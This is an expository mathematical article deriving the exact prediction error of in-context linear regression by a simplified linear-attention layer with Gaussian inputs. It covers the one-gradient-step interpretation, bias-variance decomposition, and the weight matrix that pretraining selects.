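# Exact test error of in-context linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and what it shows about generalisation

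## In-context regression and the prediction error being calculated

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. This input, called the prompt, contains the examples followed by a new case to solve. For example, given a few French words with their English translations, a large language model such as GPT-3 can translate the next French word. Large language models of this kind are transformers, networks whose central operation, attention, combines information from all the items in a sequence.

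In-context regression is the numerical version. A small prompt might hold three examples, each with two input coordinates and an output, and then a query whose output is missing:

- (1, 0) → 2
- (0, 1) → −1
- (1, 1) → 1
- (2, 1) → ?

All three outputs equal twice the first coordinate minus the second, so the correct answer is 3. A statistician would fit the two coefficients and then apply them. A network that learns in context must compute its answer from the prompt in one pass, using weights fixed during training. Its answer will usually be somewhat wrong, and the prediction error is the average squared difference between its answer and the correct one over random prompts. For a simplified attention layer and Gaussian inputs, that average has an explicit formula.

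### The data model

Every prompt has its own hidden rule, a vector w of d coefficients known as the task vector. The inputs x_1, …, x_M and the query x_query (statisticians call them covariates) are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. The outputs follow

y_i = w·x_i + ε_i,

where the errors ε_i are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². In the prompt above, d = 2, M = 3, w = (2, −1) and there is no noise. Most authors make w random too. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, draw it from a Gaussian with covariance ψ²I, so that ψ² sets the typical size of a coefficient. What matters is that w stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts. Fixed weights therefore cannot store the answer, and information about a new w has to come from the examples.

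Papers scale the inputs differently. With Λ = I and ψ² = 1, the noiseless output w·x has a variance of about d. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) set Λ = I/d, which reduces this variance to about 1. The same σ² therefore means far more noise relative to signal in their formulas.

The test case comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). The paper addresses the difficulty of telling whether a language model learns a new task from its prompt or only looks up a task from its training text. With linear functions, the experimenter chooses the distribution of tasks, so the right answer and the best method are both known. Without noise, the best method is least squares, which recovers w exactly from d examples in general position. The error from memorising can also be estimated. The network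 was trained on 32 million random task vectors in 20 dimensions, and answering with the closest of those would give an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The trained transformer's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples.

### From the attention layer to a single matrix

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, for which no one has an exact error formula. The solvable model keeps one layer and removes one operation from it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, arrange the prompt as a matrix E with d + 1 rows and M + 1 columns:

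```
E  =  | x_1   x_2   ...   x_M   x_query |
      | y_1   y_2   ...   y_M      0    |
```

The zero holds the place of the missing output. An attention layer adds to each column a weighted sum of transformed columns. In a standard transformer the weights come from a score for each pair of columns, which a function named softmax turns into positive numbers that sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores:

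f(E) = E + W_PV E (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / M.

W_KQ merges the key and query matrices, which produce the scores, and W_PV merges the value and projection matrices, which determine what each column contributes to the sum. Both are (d + 1) × (d + 1). The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of f(E), the position of the zero in E.

Reading off one entry discards half of the weights at once. The last column of E is x_query with a zero beneath it, and that zero cancels the last column of W_KQ. The bottom row of the result involves only the bottom row of W_PV. So the first d rows of W_PV and the last column of W_KQ never affect the prediction, whatever their values. Write the surviving row of W_PV as (aᵀ, v), with a vector a and a number v, and the surviving columns of W_KQ as a d × d matrix B on top of a row bᵀ. Multiplying out gives four terms:

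```
ŷ = (1/M) [  v x_query · Bᵀ Σ y_i x_i
           + (a · Σ y_i x_i)(b · x_query)
           + v (b · x_query) Σ y_i²
           + a · (Σ x_i x_iᵀ + x_query x_queryᵀ) B x_query  ]
```

Setting a and b to zero leaves only the top line. With Γ = vBᵀ the whole layer becomes

ŷ = x_query·Γ(1/M)Σ y_i x_i.

For d = 20 the two matrices hold 882 weights. Of these, 441 never reach the output and 40 more are the entries of a and b. The remaining 401 act only through the 400 entries of Γ, since doubling v and halving B changes nothing. (Zhang and colleagues use the letter Γ for the inverse of this matrix, up to scale.)

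With unlimited pretraining data, no choice of a and b does better than setting both to zero. Flipping the sign of w and of all the noise flips the sign of every output but leaves the inputs unchanged. Because the Gaussian distribution is centred on zero, the flipped prompt is exactly as likely as the original. The top two terms flip along with the right answer, but the bottom two stay the same. By symmetry, the bottom two are therefore uncorrelated with the answer and can only add error. The remaining term that involves a and b, (a·Σ y_i x_i)(b·x_query), equals x_query·(baᵀ)Σ y_i x_i, which has the same form as the top line, so Γ can absorb it.

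The published justifications for the zeros vary in strength. Wu and colleagues assume them. Zhang and colleagues start training with a = b = 0 and show that both stay at zero under gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps on the expected error. Training from a different start might end elsewhere. Two other papers prove that, in the settings they study, the zeros do not raise the lowest achievable expected error. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) allows all the weights to vary and proves this for noiseless outputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) adds noise, takes Λ = I, and proves that every minimiser gives predictions of the reduced form, with Γ a multiple of the identity.

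Pretraining on a finite list of task vectors complicates this, because such a list is not exactly symmetric about zero. Lu and colleagues study that case. They drop a, arguing that the term without any y carries no information about the task and that no direction is special in their data. They keep b, so their parameter matrix has an extra column, which multiplies the average of the y_i².

Ahn and colleagues exclude the query column from the attention sum, while Zhang and colleagues include it. The choice makes no difference when a = 0, because the query enters the sum only through x_query x_queryᵀ, which only a multiplies.

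### One gradient step from zero

The reduced prediction has a second reading, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, put forward as an account of how transformers learn in context. Suppose someone wanted to fit coefficients u to the prompt by minimising the squared error

L(u) = (1/2M) Σ (u·x_i − y_i)².

Its gradient is (1/M) Σ (u·x_i − y_i) x_i, which at u = 0 is just −(1/M) Σ y_i x_i. Gradient descent moves against the gradient by some step size. If the step size is a matrix Γ rather than a number, one step from zero lands on

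u = Γ(1/M) Σ y_i x_i,

and applying these coefficients to the query gives u·x_query, the formula for ŷ. A matrix step size, or preconditioner, can stretch the step in some directions and shrink it in others. It is needed whenever Λ is not a multiple of the identity, since the plain average of y_i x_i points towards Λw and not towards w.

The equivalence is algebraic. The network's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, and the "step" is a single multiplication by a matrix fixed during pretraining. The error comes from using this fixed matrix, as the opening prompt shows. In that prompt, the average of y_i x_i is (1/3)[(2, 0) + (0, −1) + (1, 1)] = (1, 0). With Γ = I, the prediction for the query (2, 1) is 2, but the correct value is 3. Multiplying (1, 0) by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) would give exactly w = (2, −1). That matrix is the inverse of S = (1/M) Σ x_i x_iᵀ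 for these three inputs. Least squares computes this inverse for each prompt, whereas linear attention uses the same Γ for every prompt, so Γ can at best suit the typical S.

Dropping the softmax also limits what the layer can learn. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) replace the linear rule with y = f(w·x) + noise and find that, in the high-dimensional limit, the layer learns only the linear component of f. The rest acts as extra noise, which no amount of pretraining data removes. They also note that linear attention has become more common in real-world models, so the simplification is not only a convenience for theorists. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses the same kind of layer, with the softmax removed, the key and query matrices merged, and the prediction read from the last entry.

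### Test risk and what it averages over

The test risk of a matrix Γ is the expected squared error on the query of a new prompt:

R(Γ) = E[(ŷ − y_query)²].

The average is over the inputs in the prompt, the noise in their outputs, the query, and the noise in the query's output. Γ is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues first calculate the error for a given w and then average over w, while Wu and colleagues include w in the average from the start. The error for a given w is the error on one particular rule, which may be much larger or smaller than the error on a typical rule.

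The noise in y_query is unpredictable, so the risk is always at least σ². The excess risk is the risk minus σ². (Wu and colleagues instead use "excess" for the gap between a given Γ and the best Γ.) A useful predictor must have lower excess risk than one that always predicts zero, which has excess risk w·Λw, or ψ² tr(Λ) averaged over w, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Gaussian inputs earn their place at this point. Substituting y_i = w·x_i + ε_i into the prediction gives

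ŷ − w·x_query = x_query·(ΓS − I)w + x_query·Γ(1/M) Σ ε_i x_i.

Squaring the right-hand side produces terms with S in them twice, which means products of four input coordinates. For a general distribution the averages of such products are extra unknowns. For a Gaussian with mean zero they depend on Λ alone, and Wu and colleagues derive the identity that does most of the work. In terms of S, for any positive semidefinite matrix A,

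E[S A S] = ΛAΛ + (1/M)(ΛAΛ + tr(ΛA)Λ).

S A S is an average over M² pairs of examples. A pair of different examples contributes ΛAΛ in expectation, because the two are independent. Each of the M pairs that match an example with itself contributes 2ΛAΛ + tr(ΛA)Λ. Because the prompt is finite, these M pairs leave a 1/M correction, which also appears in the risk formula. With softmax attention, the prediction would be a ratio of sums of exponentials, and this calculation would not work.

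### Four quantities that count data

"More data" can mean an increase in any of four quantities. M is the number of examples in a test prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can change it. N is the number of examples in each pretraining prompt. Training adapts the matrix Γ to prompts of this length, and changing M later does not undo that. T is the number of pretraining prompts, and k, the task diversity, is the number of distinct task vectors among them.

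T and k are the easiest to confuse. In the main experiment of Garg and colleagues, every prompt had a new task vector, so both were about 32 million. In a variant, they used only 10,000 distinct vectors, each of which could appear in many prompts with new inputs. Wu and colleagues give every prompt its own task, so k = T throughout their analysis. Lu and colleagues vary T (which they call n) and k separately, but they use the same context length, ℓ, for pretraining and testing, so M = N.

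### Senses of generalisation

A low test risk counts as generalisation, and the least demanding kind is generalisation to a new query in the same task. The model uses what the examples reveal about w to predict the output for an input outside the examples, as ordinary regression does. This needs no new task, and Lu and colleagues measure it on tasks from pretraining by drawing w from the list of k pretraining vectors and generating fresh inputs and noise.

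Testing generalisation to a new task from the same distribution requires a w that pretraining did not include. Lu and colleagues use "ICL error" only for the error in this case. According to Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, a difference of zero between their two errors means that pretraining on a task brings no advantage on it, while a large difference means the network is probably relying on memorised tasks. A predictor that only chose among the k stored vectors could do very well on pretraining tasks and badly on new ones.

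Generalisation can also mean generalisation to a changed distribution, where test prompts follow different statistics from pretraining prompts. Zhang and colleagues separate changes in the rule, the query and the covariates, whose effects differ sharply. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) gives the task vectors one covariance matrix in pretraining and another at test time. Even an exact error formula does not give the error under these changes if it assumes matching distributions.

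### Identities, limits and bounds

The theoretical results also differ in strength. The strongest are identities that hold for every finite d, M and N. The risk formulas of Zhang and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues for the optimal Γ are of this kind. Substituting d = 2 and M = 3, for example, gives the model's exact average error.

Lu and colleagues need a high-dimensional limit because their Γ comes from a finite pretraining set and is therefore random. They let d, N, k and T go to infinity together, with α = N/d, κ = k/d and τ = T/d² held fixed. T has to grow as d² because Γ has about d² entries to estimate. The resulting formula is exact only in this limit, so simulations are needed to check how well it approximates a network with finite d. In the 2025 paper on task alignment, the theoretical curves agree with simulations at d = 120, N = 240 and T = 57,600.

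Bounds up to constants are weaker. Wu and colleagues prove such a bound for pretraining by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates Γ after each prompt. When Λ = I and T is large, the expected gap between the trained Γ and the best one is at most a constant times d²/T, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore cuts the bound to roughly a quarter. But the constant is unspecified, so we can't use the bound to tell whether reaching a given error at d = 20 takes 400 prompts or 40,000.

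## The exact error for a fixed weight matrix

Take any matrix Γ, whether pretraining produced it or someone picked it by hand, and any task vector w. The test risk for that pair has a closed form that holds for every d and M. The prompt affects the prediction only through the vector

g = (1/M) Σ y_i x_i,

because ŷ = x_query·Γg. The layer in effect uses Γg as its estimate of w, and the risk depends on how far Γg tends to fall from w.

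### Averaging over the query and then over the prompt

Since y_query = w·x_query + ε, the error on the query is

ŷ − y_query = x_query·(Γg − w) − ε.

The query and its noise are independent of the prompt. For a fixed prompt, the expected square of this error is therefore

(Γg − w)ᵀΛ(Γg − w) + σ².

This is a quadratic function of g, so its average over prompts depends only on the mean and the covariance of g. The mean is E[yx] = Λw, because the noise averages out. The covariance is that of a single product yx divided by M, because g averages M independent products. Call the covariance matrix of yx Σ. (Standing alone, Σ is this matrix. In front of indexed terms it is still a sum.)

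For any random vector u with mean m and covariance C, the average of uᵀΛu is mᵀΛm + tr(ΛC). Here u = Γg − w has mean (ΓΛ − I)w and covariance ΓΣΓᵀ/M, which gives

risk = σ² + wᵀ(ΓΛ − I)ᵀΛ(ΓΛ − I)w + (1/M) tr(ΛΓΣΓᵀ).

Nothing so far requires Gaussian inputs. They come in when we work out Σ = E[y²xxᵀ] − ΛwwᵀΛ. Expanding y² = (w·x + ε)² and averaging over the noise leaves

E[y²xxᵀ] = E[(w·x)²xxᵀ] + σ²Λ,

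and the first term on the right contains products of four input coordinates.

### Fourth moments of a Gaussian vector

A single Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance λ has E[x⁴] = 3λ². The 3 counts the ways to split four factors into two pairs. Isserlis' theorem extends this to several coordinates:

E[x_i x_j x_k x_l] = Λ_ij Λ_kl + Λ_ik Λ_jl + Λ_il Λ_jk.

Now take a fixed symmetric matrix A. The (i, j) entry of xxᵀAxxᵀ is the sum of x_i x_k A_kl x_l x_j over k and l. Pairing x_i with x_j leaves x_k with x_l and contributes tr(ΛA)Λ. The other two pairings contribute ΛAΛ each. Hence

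E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] = 2ΛAΛ + tr(ΛA)Λ.

Statisticians have long known this identity. *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning* (2014), for example, lists it among the standard properties of Wishart matrices, which are random matrices of the form Q = Σ x_i x_iᵀ with independent Gaussian x_i. For M such vectors, Hagedorn (2022), in *Expected Value of Matrix Quadratic Forms with Wishart distributed Random Matrices*, proves

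E[QAQ] = M tr(ΛA)Λ + (M² + M)ΛAΛ.

Setting M = 1 recovers the single-vector identity. Dividing by M² gives the identity for S = Q/M from the previous section. Hagedorn wanted to compute the gradient noise of stochastic gradient descent on random quadratic functions, which involves the same products.

To finish the risk formula, set A = wwᵀ. Then xxᵀAxxᵀ = (w·x)²xxᵀ, with average 2ΛwwᵀΛ + (wᵀΛw)Λ. Adding σ²Λ and subtracting ΛwwᵀΛ leaves

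Σ = (wᵀΛw + σ²)Λ + ΛwwᵀΛ.

Published results agree with this. Zhang and colleagues give the same Σ for noiseless outputs. Averaging ΛwwᵀΛ + Σ/M over random w gives the second-moment matrix of g that Wu and colleagues use in their risk formula.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) derives the error differently. It stacks each x_i and its y_i into one vector with d + 1 entries, which is Gaussian because y_i is a linear function of Gaussian variables. The whole prompt then enters the calculation through one Wishart matrix, and a single use of Hagedorn's theorem gives the error. The formula also covers attention weights that the reduced prediction sets to zero. When those weights are zero, it expands to the expression above, apart from a scaling convention. The paper's attention layer divides by the number of columns, M + 1, rather than M, which multiplies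 every prediction by M/(M + 1).

### Noise, bias and variance

The σ² is the unavoidable noise in the query's output, and the other two terms make up the excess risk.

The term wᵀ(ΓΛ − I)ᵀΛ(ΓΛ − I)w is the squared bias, which doesn't depend on M. As the prompt grows, g converges to Λw and the layer's estimate converges to ΓΛw, so a longer prompt doesn't remove the difference between ΓΛw and w. The squared bias is zero for every w only if Γ = Λ⁻¹.

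The last term is the variance, which arises because g changes from prompt to prompt. It shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Inserting Σ splits it into two parts:

```
from label noise:     (σ²/M) tr(ΛΓΛΓᵀ)

from random inputs:   (1/M) [ (wᵀΛw) tr(ΛΓΛΓᵀ)  +  wᵀΛΓᵀΛΓΛw ]
```

The second part remains when σ² = 0, because noiseless outputs give g = Sw and the sample matrix S differs from Λ in every finite prompt.

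The terms wᵀΛw and σ² multiply the same trace, and their sum is the variance of y. When the layer estimates one coefficient, the other coefficients also affect the outputs, and the layer cannot subtract their effect without inverting S. Their effect therefore adds as much error to that estimate as noise of the same variance.

With Γ = Λ⁻¹ the bias vanishes and the trace equals d, so that

excess risk = [(d + 1) wᵀΛw + dσ²] / M.

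The unbiased layer therefore does worse than always answering zero (excess risk wᵀΛw) until M exceeds d + 1 + dσ²/(wᵀΛw). Lee and colleagues find this effect in a layer pretrained on long prompts. In their noiseless example with inputs of equal variance and pretraining prompts of 1,000 examples, any test prompt with between 1 and d − 2 examples gives a larger error than an empty prompt, for which the layer predicts zero. (Their threshold is slightly lower than d + 1 because of the extra factor M/(M + 1).)

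Accepting some bias can reduce the total. Suppose Λ is diagonal with entries λ_i, and Γ is diagonal with entries γ_i. Write c_i = γ_i λ_i for the fraction of w_i that the layer recovers on average. The formula becomes

excess risk = Σ λ_i w_i² [(1 − c_i)² + c_i²/M] + (wᵀΛw + σ²) Σ c_i² / M.

Fully recovering a direction adds (wᵀΛw + σ²)/M to the last sum, however little that direction contributes to the output. For example, with d = 2, M = 10, w = (1, 1), no noise, and input variances 1.9 and 0.1, recovering both coefficients without bias gives an excess risk of 0.6. Ignoring the second coefficient adds a squared bias of 0.1 but lowers the variance to 0.39, for a total of 0.49. Pretraining trades bias against variance in this way when it minimises the risk over Γ.

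### Arbitrary labels

The derivation barely used the linear rule, so it extends to outputs that depend on the inputs in any way, provided the moments involved are finite. Let

a = Λ⁻¹E[xy],

the coefficients of the best linear predictor of y. The residual y − a·x is uncorrelated with x by construction. In the error on the query, a takes the place of w and the residual takes the place of the noise, and the cross terms still average to zero. The result is

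risk = E[(y − a·x)²] + aᵀ(ΓΛ − I)ᵀΛ(ΓΛ − I)a + (1/M) tr(ΛΓΣΓᵀ),

where Σ is still the covariance matrix of xy. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the particular Γ that their pretraining produces. Their theorem contains a long term divided by the square of the pretraining prompt length, which is the squared bias of that Γ written out.

Keeping the old expression for Σ and counting the residual as extra label noise can give a badly wrong result, because a residual can be uncorrelated with x and still depend on it. Suppose there is one standard Gaussian input and y = x³. The best linear predictor is 3x, and the residual x³ − 3x has variance 6. With Γ = 1 there is no bias, and Σ is the variance of x⁴, which is 96, so the risk is 6 + 96/M. A linear rule y = 3x + noise, with noise variance 6, has Σ = 24 and risk 6 + 24/M. The error from a finite prompt is four times as large for the cubic rule,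 although the best linear predictor has the same error on both.

This discrepancy fades in high dimension. If y = f(w·x) and Λ = I, the variance of xy in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to w is E[y²], as it would be with independent noise. The variance differs only along w. This is why the nonlinear part of a rule can act as plain noise in the high-dimensional limit but not in one dimension.

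### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Hagedorn's proof uses the Gaussian assumption twice. It rotates the inputs to uncorrelated coordinates with variances D_i. Because the inputs are Gaussian, these coordinates are independent, so E[x_i²x_j²] = D_i D_j for i ≠ j, and each has fourth moment 3D_i². Non-Gaussian inputs with the same Λ can violate either fact. If they do, the random-input part of the variance changes, but the noise term, the squared bias and the label-noise part of the variance stay the same because they depend only on second moments.

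For Λ = I and Γ = ηI, that part is η²/M times the trace of the covariance of (w·x)x, which equals

E[(w·x)²|x|²] − |w|².

Gaussian inputs make this (d + 1)|w|². If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 but have fourth moment q instead of 3, the factor d + 1 becomes d − 2 + q. Coordinates that are +1 or −1 with equal probability have q = 1 and give d − 1. For d = 1 this is zero, because the input's square is always 1 and S therefore never varies. The Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, has q = 6 and gives d + 4. At d = 20 the factors for the ±1, Gaussian and Laplace cases are 19, 21 and 24, so the Gaussian formula is a fair approximation for the other two.

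Dependence between coordinates affects the factor more. Suppose each input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale s, with E[s²] = 1. The coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they tend to be large together, and the factor becomes E[s⁴](d + 2) − 1. If s² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, E[s⁴] = 1.25 and the factor at d = 20 is 26.5. Unlike the effect of q, this effect grows with the dimension, so it does not become negligible when d is large.

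### One step size for every direction

The formula is simplest when all input directions have the same variance and the layer treats them alike. With Λ = I and Γ = ηI, the prediction is one ordinary gradient step of size η from zero, and

excess risk = |w|² [(1 − η)² + η²(d + 1)/M] + σ²η²d/M.

The three parts are the squared bias, the variance from random inputs and the variance from label noise. Collecting powers of η turns this into

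excess risk = |w|² (1 − 2η + η²/η*), where η* = M / (M + d + 1 + dσ²/|w|²).

The excess risk is a parabola in η, with a minimum of |w|²(1 − η*) at η = η*. The best step η* is always less than 1, and it gets smaller with fewer examples or more noise. At η = 2η*, the excess risk is |w|², the same as for always predicting zero, and larger steps do worse than that.

Duraisamy (2024), in *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent*, derives the same risk and the same best step size for the gradient step without a transformer. The step may start from any coefficients w_0, so |w − w_0|² replaces |w|². Duraisamy compares the formula with simulations in 40 dimensions at η = 1 and three signal-to-noise ratios, using 500 random prompts and 500 test evaluations for each prompt length.

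The printed theorem writes the outputs as W_1x_i + σ²z_i with z_i standard normal, which would make the noise variance σ⁴. The proof uses σz_i, and the stated formula is correct only with σz_i. The theorem also allows m outputs at once and, in the notation used here, gives the noise contribution as σ²(m + η²d/M). The second term in the parentheses should be η²md/M, because each output adds its own noise to the estimate. The two formulas agree for a single output.

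For example, if d = 20, M = 40, |w|² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best step is 40/(40 + 21 + 5) = 40/66, or about 0.61. The noise level and |w| are usually unknown, so Duraisamy suggests using the noiseless value M/(M + d + 1) in practice, which here is 40/61, or about 0.66.

| Step size η | Squared bias | From random inputs | From label noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.650 |
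| 40/61 | 0.119 | 0.226 | 0.054 | 0.398 |
| 40/66 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.046 | 0.394 |

Ignoring the noise barely increases the error here, but requiring zero bias increases it a lot. The randomness of the inputs accounts for most of the variance in every row. Removing the label noise would only lower the excess risk at η = 1 from 0.65 to 0.525, even though 40 noiseless examples are twice as many as needed to determine all 20 coefficients.

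The best step for one prompt length can be poor for another. In this example the lowest possible excess risk is 26/(M + 26), which is 0.061 at M = 400. A layer that keeps its step at 40/66 has an excess risk of 0.179 at that length, and no number of examples brings it below its squared bias of 0.155. The full step η = 1 is much worse than 40/66 at 40 examples, but its excess risk at 400 is only 0.065.

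### How far one error can lie from the average

The risk is an average, and a user who asks one query sees one error. For a fixed w and a fixed prompt, the error on a random query is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

r = σ² + (Γg − w)ᵀΛ(Γg − w).

The squared error ℓ is then r times the square of a standard normal variable. Its standard deviation is √2 times its mean, so individual errors would scatter widely even if every prompt were equally informative. Variation in r from prompt to prompt adds to the scatter.

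Duraisamy calculates the combined variance exactly, which takes products of eight Gaussian coordinates. For Λ = I and η = 1 it is

```
V =  σ⁴     [ 2 + 4d/M + (2d² + 6d)/M² + (6d² + 12d)/M³ ]
   + σ²|w|² [ (4d + 4)/M + (4d² + 16d + 12)/M² + (12d² + 60d + 72)/M³ ]
   + |w|⁴   [ (2d² + 10d + 20)/M² + (6d² + 48d + 90)/M³ ]
```

In the worked case, V = 1.83, so a single squared error has a standard deviation of 1.35. Its mean is 0.90, the sum of the excess risk (0.65) and the noise (0.25).

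Most of that spread comes from the query. Because ℓ is r times a squared standard normal, its variance is 2(E[r])² + 3Var(r). Solving for Var(r) gives (1.83 − 1.62)/3 = 0.07, so r has a standard deviation of 0.26. The average squared error over many queries to the same prompt would therefore be about 0.90, give or take 0.26 depending on the prompt.

The shorter step narrows this range as well as lowering the mean. Duraisamy's proof also gives the second moment of ℓ for general η. At η = 40/66, it implies a mean of 0.64, and the standard deviation of r between prompts falls to 0.10.

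To turn the variance into a guarantee, Duraisamy uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random variable can stray far from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ℓ ≤ σ² + [(d + 1)|w|² + dσ²]/M + √(V/δ).

This bound holds for the full step η = 1 and contains no unknown constants. In the worked case, it is 6.95 for δ = 0.05. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean and the variance. If r were the same for every prompt, 95% of squared errors would fall below about 3.5. Applying the same inequality to r instead of ℓ shows that at least 95% of prompts have an average error below 2.1.

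For noiseless outputs and large d, Duraisamy simplifies the bound to (d/M)(1 + √(2/δ))|w|². The mean is then about (d/M)|w|², so the bound is about 1 + √(2/δ) times the mean regardless of prompt length, or about 7.3 times for δ = 0.05. More examples reduce the average error but don't make a single error more predictable relative to that average.

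## The weights that pretraining selects

The risk formula above treats Γ as fixed. Pretraining determines Γ, and with unlimited pretraining prompts the resulting Γ also has a closed form. Suppose each pretraining prompt has N examples and a new task vector drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance ψ²I. The risk averaged over tasks is then a quadratic function of Γ, and its minimum can be found with elementary algebra.

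### Completing the square

The layer estimates w by Γg, where g is the average of y_i x_i over the N examples. For a given w, the mean of g is Λw, so E[wgᵀ] = ψ²Λ. The second moment of g follows from its mean and covariance in the previous section:

G = E[ggᵀ] = ψ²Λ [ ((N+1)/N)Λ + ((tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/N) I ].

Multiplying out (Γg − w)ᵀΛ(Γg − w) and averaging gives

excess risk = ψ² tr Λ − 2ψ² tr(ΛΓΛ) + tr(ΛΓGΓᵀ).

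Now let Γ* be the inverse of the square bracket in G:

Γ* = [ ((N+1)/N)Λ + ((tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/N) I ]⁻¹.

Then GΓ* = ψ²Λ, which turns the middle term into −2 tr(ΛΓGΓ*) and completes the square:

excess risk = ψ² tr(Λ − Γ*Λ²) + tr(Λ(Γ − Γ*)G(Γ − Γ*)ᵀ).

The second term is never negative. If the inputs vary in every direction, it is zero only at Γ = Γ*, so the minimiser is unique and the first term is the lowest possible excess risk. Wu and colleagues prove this result with label noise. Earlier work by Ahn and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues gave the noiseless case.

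The second term is the test error added by using any other matrix. If the coordinate axes are the principal directions of the inputs and entry (i, j) of Γ is off by δ, the test error rises by λ_i G_jj δ², which is small when both directions have low variance. In the 20-dimensional case with 40 examples, the full step Γ = I adds 0.256, the difference between the 0.650 and 0.394 in the earlier table.

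Γ* also equals E[wgᵀ]G⁻¹, the textbook formula for a linear regression of w on g. Pretraining is therefore a regression with one data point per prompt, although the network is given only an output that depends on w, not w itself. Λ, which weights the error on the query, does not appear in this formula, so changing only the distribution of the pretraining queries would not change Γ*.

### Why the best matrix is smaller than the inverse covariance

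As N grows, Γ* approaches Λ⁻¹, the matrix that removes all bias. For finite N it is smaller. In a principal direction with variance λ_i, the layer recovers on average the fraction

c_i = N / (N + 1 + (tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/λ_i)

of the true coefficient, and the minimum excess risk is ψ² Σ λ_i(1 − c_i).

The numerator of (tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/λ_i is the variance of y divided by ψ². It includes the signal's variance because the signal adds to the error in the same way as label noise. The extra 1 comes from random variation in x_i². The layer therefore still shrinks coefficients when σ² = 0. It recovers half of a coefficient when N = 1 + (tr Λ + σ²/ψ²)/λ_i, so directions with low variance need the most examples.

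When Λ = I, the fraction is N/(N + d + 1 + σ²/ψ²), which is the best step size from the previous section with N in place of M. The dimension d acts like additional noise. When the variances are unequal, tr Λ/λ_i replaces d. If three directions carry nearly all the variance in equal shares, this ratio is about three for each of them, however many other coordinates the inputs have.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the unbiased matrix had an excess risk of 0.60, and ignoring the second coefficient lowered it to 0.49. With ψ² = 1, Γ* recovers 83% of the first coefficient and 32% of the second, and its excess risk is 0.39.

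Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected squared error, and multiplying a gradient by the inverse of Λ gives a Newton step. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the layer as taking a regularised Newton step on the prompt. The amount of regularisation depends on N and the pretraining distribution, and is fixed in the weights before the layer is given any test prompt.

The choice of prior matters as well. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, let w have any covariance matrix Ψ. Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Λ^½ΨΛ^½, so that each μ_i is the variance that one direction contributes to the output, and let V = Σ μ_i + σ² be the total variance of y. Then

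minimum risk = V − Σ Nμ_i² / ((N+1)μ_i + V).

When Ψ = ψ²I, this reduces to the earlier result. For inputs with unequal variances, Mahankali and colleagues use the prior Ψ = Λ⁻¹, which makes every direction contribute equally to the output. The shrinkage is then the same in all directions, so the best matrix is Λ⁻¹ times a single number.

Li and colleagues also study prompts whose examples resemble the query, as a simple model of systems that retrieve relevant documents before answering. Each example has correlation α with the query. For large d, with α no larger than about 1/√d, the best weights give roughly the same risk as an ordinary prompt with (α²d + 1)N examples would. In 400 dimensions, a correlation of 0.1 makes each example worth about five ordinary ones.

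### Whether training reaches the minimum

A formula for the best weights does not guarantee that training finds them. Ahn et al. and Mahankali et al. find the minimum of the pretraining loss without analysing the training process. Mahankali et al. prove their result by rewriting the loss, for Λ = I, as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's coefficients and those of ridge regression. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor here, but it requires a matrix inverse that the layer cannot compute. Pretraining that reaches the minimum therefore selects the layer whose coefficients are closest on average to the ridge coefficients.

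Mahankali and colleagues extend this to nonlinear pretraining tasks. They keep Λ = I and draw each task from a family of functions whose distribution stays the same when the inputs are rotated or the sign of the output is flipped, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The best layer still takes one plain gradient step on a linear regression. Only the step size depends on the family, and it is zero if the functions have no linear component.

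Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for noiseless prompts, under gradient flow on the expected error. The difficulty is that the risk is convex in Γ but not in the weights, because Γ = vBᵀ is a product of a number v from the value matrix and a matrix B from the key-query matrix. At v = 0 and B = 0, for instance, the gradient vanishes although the error is not minimal. Their starting point is

v = s and B = sΘΘᵀ,

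with all other weights at zero, where the squared entries of ΘΘᵀ sum to 1 and ΘΛ is not zero. The scale s must satisfy s²√d/γ < 2, where γ is the smallest eigenvalue of Γ*. For d = 20, N = 40 and Λ = I this means s < 0.54. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimum, at which vBᵀ = Γ*.

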